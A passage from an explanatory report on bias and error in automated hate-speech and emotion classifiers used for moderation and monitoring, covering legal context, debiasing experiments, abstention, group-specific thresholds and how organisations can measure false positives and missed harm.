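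Surveys of moderation are larger but have a different weakness. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, found that these three groups reported more removals of posts and accounts than other users did, but the removed material differed. Conservatives often reported losing posts that platforms had judged offensive, hateful or false under their rules. Transgender users reported losing posts about transgender or queer issues, and posts removed as "adult" although they followed the rules. Black users often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice.

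The survey relied on users' own accounts, and they may have misremembered their posts or described them favourably. It also couldn't separate decisions by software from decisions by human moderators. It still shows that a count of removals is a poor measure of bias, because two groups can lose the same number of posts even when one mostly broke the rules and the other was mostly misread.

Monitoring can also change what people write before any classifier makes a mistake. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed Facebook users a made-up news post about US air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to speak up if they thought most Americans disagreed with them, mainly among those who considered the surveillance justified. The experiment measured what people said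 they would do and concerned surveillance in general, so it can't show how many people stay silent because of emotion or hate detection. If the effect is real, it also distorts the results of monitoring, because the people who keep posting are no longer typical of the community.

### Text and the law on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban barely applies to the systems described here. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or ways of moving. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission explained that the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text, because that does not use biometric data, though it does cover inferring emotion from the way someone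 types.

An EU school therefore can't normally use software that infers anger from a pupil's face or typing rhythm, but it can run an emotion classifier on the words she types without breaking this rule. The usual reasons for the ban are that emotion recognition is unreliable, varies between cultures and can lead to discrimination, and the evidence on dialect and sarcasm shows that all three apply to text too. There is still some reason to treat text differently, because people can choose their words more easily than their expressions, and a carelessly drafted ban on analysing text would also cover spam filters and customer surveys.

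Other parts of the Act can still cover a text system because of its purpose. Software that assesses the risk posed by someone entering the EU counts as high-risk, for instance, and the Act forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. A European border agency that used a tool like ONYX to assess travellers could fall under the first rule even if it ignored the emotion charts. The EU's data protection law also applies to posts that can be linked to a person.

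In the United States, the dispute is mainly about free speech and unreasonable searches. ICE's monitoring has prompted a First Amendment lawsuit (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*). In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A label on a single post cannot establish recklessness. But the rule applies when the government punishes a threat. An agency can read public posts, label them and visit the people who wrote them without bringing a charge that would test the label in court.

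## Experiments in reducing the errors

Because a court may never test these labels, preventing wrong ones is mostly up to developers and buyers. Researchers have tested several remedies, but few experiments report both false positives and missed harm, so for most remedies it is hard to judge how much reducing one kind of error increases the other.

### Weakening the link between dialect and toxicity

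The early remedies changed how developers trained the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used the same two tweet collections as Sap and colleagues. Annotators had labelled 71% of the African American English in one test set as toxic, and 97% in the other. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) found that 94% of the African American English in another dataset was labelled toxic, compared with 36% of the standard English. A classifier can match such labels well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

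Xia and colleagues tried to hide the dialect from the classifier. An encoder turned each tweet into numbers, a classifier used the numbers to predict abuse, and a third network, the adversary, used them to guess the dialect. Training alternated between improving the adversary and changing the encoder so that the adversary could only guess at random. The encoder and classifier minimised this penalty:

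Penalty = α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (how far the adversary's guess is from 50%)

The researchers set α at 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect. In one collection, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier called offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. In the other, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but the rise means little because it amounts to about two of the 49 harmless tweets in the dialect in the test set. Longer training sharply reduced accuracy, so the method couldn't remove all trace of the dialect without damaging the classifier. The study doesn't report what share of abuse either version of the classifier missed.

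*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on the first of those collections. One trained the classifier to rely less on dialect. Another kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy examples teach shortcuts. Another corrected the labels by using GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. The last column of the table compares how often each classifier flagged tweets by African American and white authors in a separate collection.

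| Training method | False positive rate, African American English | F1 | Flags on African American authors' tweets, relative to white authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 92.3 | 1.74 times |
| Trained to discount dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 1.67 times |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 92.6 | 1.84 times |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 | 1.53 times |

Keeping the hardest third reduced false positives on the dialect but slightly widened the gap between authors. Correcting the labels did best on both measures, although it changed only 954 tweets. It also leads to missed harm that F1 doesn't show. The researchers checked 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes, so the method may have taught the classifier that roughly 150 toxic tweets were harmless. They advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

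In a related experiment, training the classifier to discount swear words cut false positives on tweets with swearing from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. F1 also fell on the tweets with swearing despite the drop in false positives, so the classifier must have missed more abuse.

Few customers can retrain the LLMs they now use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests a method that needs no training but requires access to a model's internal numbers. The method finds a direction in those numbers that corresponds to dialect and shifts them along it as the model runs. Across six open models, this worked about twice as well as the best alternative at getting them to continue a text in the dialect. Nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces false hate labels. Training on a wider range of writing has so far reduced false anger only slightly, as Latimer's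 results showed.

### Ten questions instead of one

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM answer ten separate yes-or-no questions about a post instead of judging directly whether it is hateful. The questions include whether the post uses a slur, dehumanises a group, threatens harm or merely quotes hateful words. A decision tree trained on labelled posts then turns the ten answers into a verdict. Anyone can trace how the answers led to it, which would help a person who wanted to appeal.

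The checklist had a higher AUC than a direct question in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. With a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, it raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck and from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain. Part of the gain may come from the examples in the checklist prompts and from the fact that the tree was trained on labelled posts from other collections, since the direct question had neither advantage. Fine-tuning the same model gave slightly better results than the checklist on unfamiliar collections after training on the largest dataset (0.91 compared with 0.90), but much worse results after training on HateXplain (0.66 compared with 0.90).

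Girón and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so it's unknown whether their method reduces wrong flags. One of their examples suggests that a checklist can still misread dialect. A post that appears to be in African American English used a form of the n-word and called people dirty. Annotators had labelled it harmless, but the LLM marked it as containing a slur, endorsing the insult and using dehumanising wording, and the tree flagged it. The researchers call the annotators' label a clear mistake. It might be, but the word is often harmless in the dialect, and the researchers don't say whether anyone who speaks it reviewed the post. Larger models' trees also relied more on the question about slurs, which could make this kind of error more common.

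The method needs ten LLM calls for each post. The Mistral model took about 1.2 seconds per post on a single graphics card, so a million posts would take two weeks.

### Explaining a word before judging it

The Greek word for "sister" can also mean "nun" or be an insult for a gay man. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built vocabularies of such terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes a term's offensive and harmless uses. When a post contains a listed term, an LLM uses the description to work out which meaning applies and decides whether the use is hateful. With a separate prompt, an LLM also checks the post for hate without the vocabulary. The system flags the post if either step finds hate.

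Eighteen people who work with organisations on issues such as online abuse and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets for the test. The error rates in the table are approximate and are based on the precision and recall reported in the study. The first figure in each cell is for the general prompt alone and the second is for the full system.

| Language and model | False positive rate | Hateful tweets missed |
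|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6% → 8% | 24% → 11% |
| English, small Llama model | 12% → 18% | 22% → 18% |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4% → 4% | 14% → 9% |
| French, small Llama model | 5% → 7% | 47% → 27% |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17% → 19% | 13% → 8% |
| Greek, small Llama model | 8% → 12% | 25% → 14% |

With Claude, the explanations more than halved missed hate in English and raised false positives by two points. With the small Llama model in English, false positives rose by more than missed hate fell. The explanations couldn't have reduced false positives in this design, because the vocabulary step can only add flags. A system that let the explanation overturn a flag might reduce them, but the study didn't test one. The descriptions would also have to be current. Liartis and colleagues found that some descriptions treated reclaimed uses as derogatory because Wiktionary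 was out of date, and they corrected these where they could. Better descriptions might still only make a model more lenient, as a policy statement on reclaimed slurs did with ShieldGemma.

### Filters built for one culture

A filter built for one culture might handle local norms better than a general one. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) presents such a filter for chatbots that serve Arabic speakers. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and, separately, on fit with norms widely shared in Arab societies. For example, an answer that simply says frog meat is fine to eat might score high on harmlessness and low on cultural fit. Operators choose their own threshold for each score.

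On 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions, the best version's cultural score differed from the average of three human raters by 0.79 points. Individual raters differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. The researchers conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other. However, the comparison favours the filter, because an average of three ratings is steadier than an average of two. On another measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, the filter did worse than the raters (0.54 compared with 0.64).

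The evidence for training in the language itself is stronger. When the researchers translated standard safety tests into Arabic, the average F1 of WildGuard, a mainly English filter, fell from 0.86 to 0.57. The average for a version of FanarGuard fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

None of this measures false positives on social media posts. FanarGuard also, by design, does not account for differences between Arab communities, and much of its Arabic training text came from Google Translate, so it may handle dialects poorly. Its list of sensitive subjects includes blasphemy, gender roles and politics. A monitoring agency that used such a filter could mistake dissent, or the views of a religious minority, for harm.

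### The thread, the speaker and the intent

Many labelling errors happen because annotators see only an isolated post. Wang and colleagues reviewed papers describing 42 abuse datasets. Twenty mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators, 15 gave annotators some context, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. Detection software rarely used such information either. Of 168 papers on it, 16 used information about the post's author, and only two took account of a platform's rules.

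They recommend giving annotators and models the conversation, the user's history and the norms of the platform. Their demonstration used a few invented statements, so it can't show how far false positives would fall or how much more harm a system would miss. In the earlier experiments, telling crowdworkers and LLMs the writer's dialect, which is one kind of context, had mixed results.

Using context has other drawbacks. Annotators may agree less when they have more to interpret. A user's history is also personal information, so a school or police force that improved accuracy this way would have to collect more of it about people who have done nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues also suggest asking users what they mean before they post. That would help people who quote hate to oppose it, but anyone making a threat could lie.

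### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system can also abstain on uncertain posts. It might leave posts that score below 0.3 alone, act on those above 0.9 and send the rest to a reviewer. This works only if the score is a good indicator of doubt. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be highest on posts that people disagree about, so using confidence to choose which posts to review can keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from reaching reviewers.

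Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for a better way to identify posts that need human review. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression, and asked each to decide whether to keep or remove a post and explain why. Software then measured how similar the explanations were. If the roles gave similar explanations but reached different verdicts, the post probably raised a conflict of values, which a person should settle. On 1,000 posts, this method had a 72% chance of ranking a post that divided human annotators above one that didn't. The figure was 61% for a single model's stated confidence and 66% for a count of the five votes.

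The gain over counting votes is modest, and the test measured disagreement among people, not mistakes by the software. If all five roles misread a dialect in the same way, the post would look like an easy case. The method may also save reviewers little work, because the roles agreed for similar reasons on only 41 of the 1,000 posts, the group that the researchers consider ready for automatic decisions.

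*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses a different sign of doubt for posts that mix languages. It compares the system's decision on the original post with its decision on a plain English version, and sends the post to a person if the two differ. This could catch errors caused by wording, as long as the English version is accurate.

Abstention also requires enough people who can read the posts. In a simulation of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that about 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. If a system abstains more often in a language with too few moderators, those posts may be left waiting for review.

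### Separate thresholds for two groups

If a classifier scores harmless posts in a dialect too high, an operator could raise the threshold for flagging posts in that dialect. In an invented example, dialect speakers and other users write 10,000 posts per group, and 100 in each group are harmful.

| Group | Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
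| Other users | 0.5 | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 20 of 100 | 29% |
| Dialect speakers | 0.5 | 396 of 9,900 (4%) | 15 of 100 | 18% |
| Dialect speakers | 0.7 | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 25 of 100 | 27% |

Raising the threshold to 0.7 gives both groups the same false positive rate and nearly the same precision. It spares dialect speakers 198 false alarms and misses ten more harmful posts. Even if a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the change does more good than harm overall. But those ten posts may well target dialect speakers themselves, who would lose some protection.

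The operator also has to know which group each user belongs to. If software recognises only 70% of the dialect speakers' posts, the rest keep the lower threshold, and the group's false positive rate falls only to 2.6%, assuming recognised and unrecognised posts get similar scores. A racist user could also imitate the dialect to get the higher threshold. A monitoring agency would have to infer something close to race for everyone it watched, and those records could do more harm than the false flags.

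The case for separate thresholds is weaker when harm really is more common in one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example, unrelated to speech, in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 0.50, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%. This makes the two rates nearly equal, but only by flagging many more harmless members of the second group, and it doesn't help the first group.

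*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that different base rates alone can't justify different thresholds, though they may be justified if errors harm one group more. It also considers it unfair for a score to mean different things for different groups, as in the dialect example. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes fairness work on deployed systems, explains why a moderation team chose not to equalise error rates. The team would have had to set a more lenient threshold for the group that produced more bullying, and so treat missed bullying from that group as less serious.

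The law may rule out dialect-based thresholds in some settings. US courts apply their strictest test when a government body treats people differently by race, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race on employment tests. It is uncertain how a court would treat a threshold based on dialect, but a public school or police force that used one could expect a legal challenge. EU data protection law restricts the use of data that reveal a person's ethnic origin or religion.

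### What to measure before use

None of these experiments shows how often a system will misread the people a particular organisation plans to monitor. To find out, the organisation would need to run the system, at the threshold it plans to use, on a random sample of posts from each group, labelled by several people who know how that group's members write. Ghimire built an interactive tool with an adjustable threshold to show how an apparently neutral setting turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

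About 1,000 harmless posts per group would give a rough false positive rate. If the system wrongly flagged 20 of them, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. The organisation should also report the rate separately for posts that are easy to misread, such as those with slang, swearing or quoted insults. *Fairness On The Ground* points out that a group's false positive rate depends on how many obviously harmless messages the group sends, so many birthday greetings could hide the misreading of its other messages. The choice of texts can also inflate a group's rate, as reclaimed slurs did in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*.

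The organisation should estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, using the proportion of hateful posts in the stream it will monitor. In the English test by Liartis and colleagues, half the tweets were hateful, and 92% of the full system's flags were correct when it used Claude. If its error rates stayed the same on a stream where 0.29% of posts were hateful, as on Twitter in 2022, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because ordinary harmless posts are probably easier to recognise than the harmless ones in the test. The organisation can check by running a trial in which nobody acts on the flags, then labelling a few hundred flagged posts from each group. If people will review the flags, it should measure their decisions too, and it should repeat all the tests whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

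Missed harm is the hardest to measure, because harmful posts are so rare among unflagged ones. If annotators read *n* random unflagged posts and find no harm, the true share of harmful posts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example of a million posts, the system found 800 harmful posts and left 979,220 posts unflagged. If annotators read 3,000 random posts from the unflagged set and found no harm, the true share could still be 0.1%, or about 980 missed posts, and recall could be as low as 45%. Reading more posts that scored just below the threshold would find some of the missed harm, but it would reveal little about harmful posts that scored near zero. An organisation that can't label tens of thousands of posts can still measure false positives and precision for each group, but it shouldn't promise that the system finds most threats.
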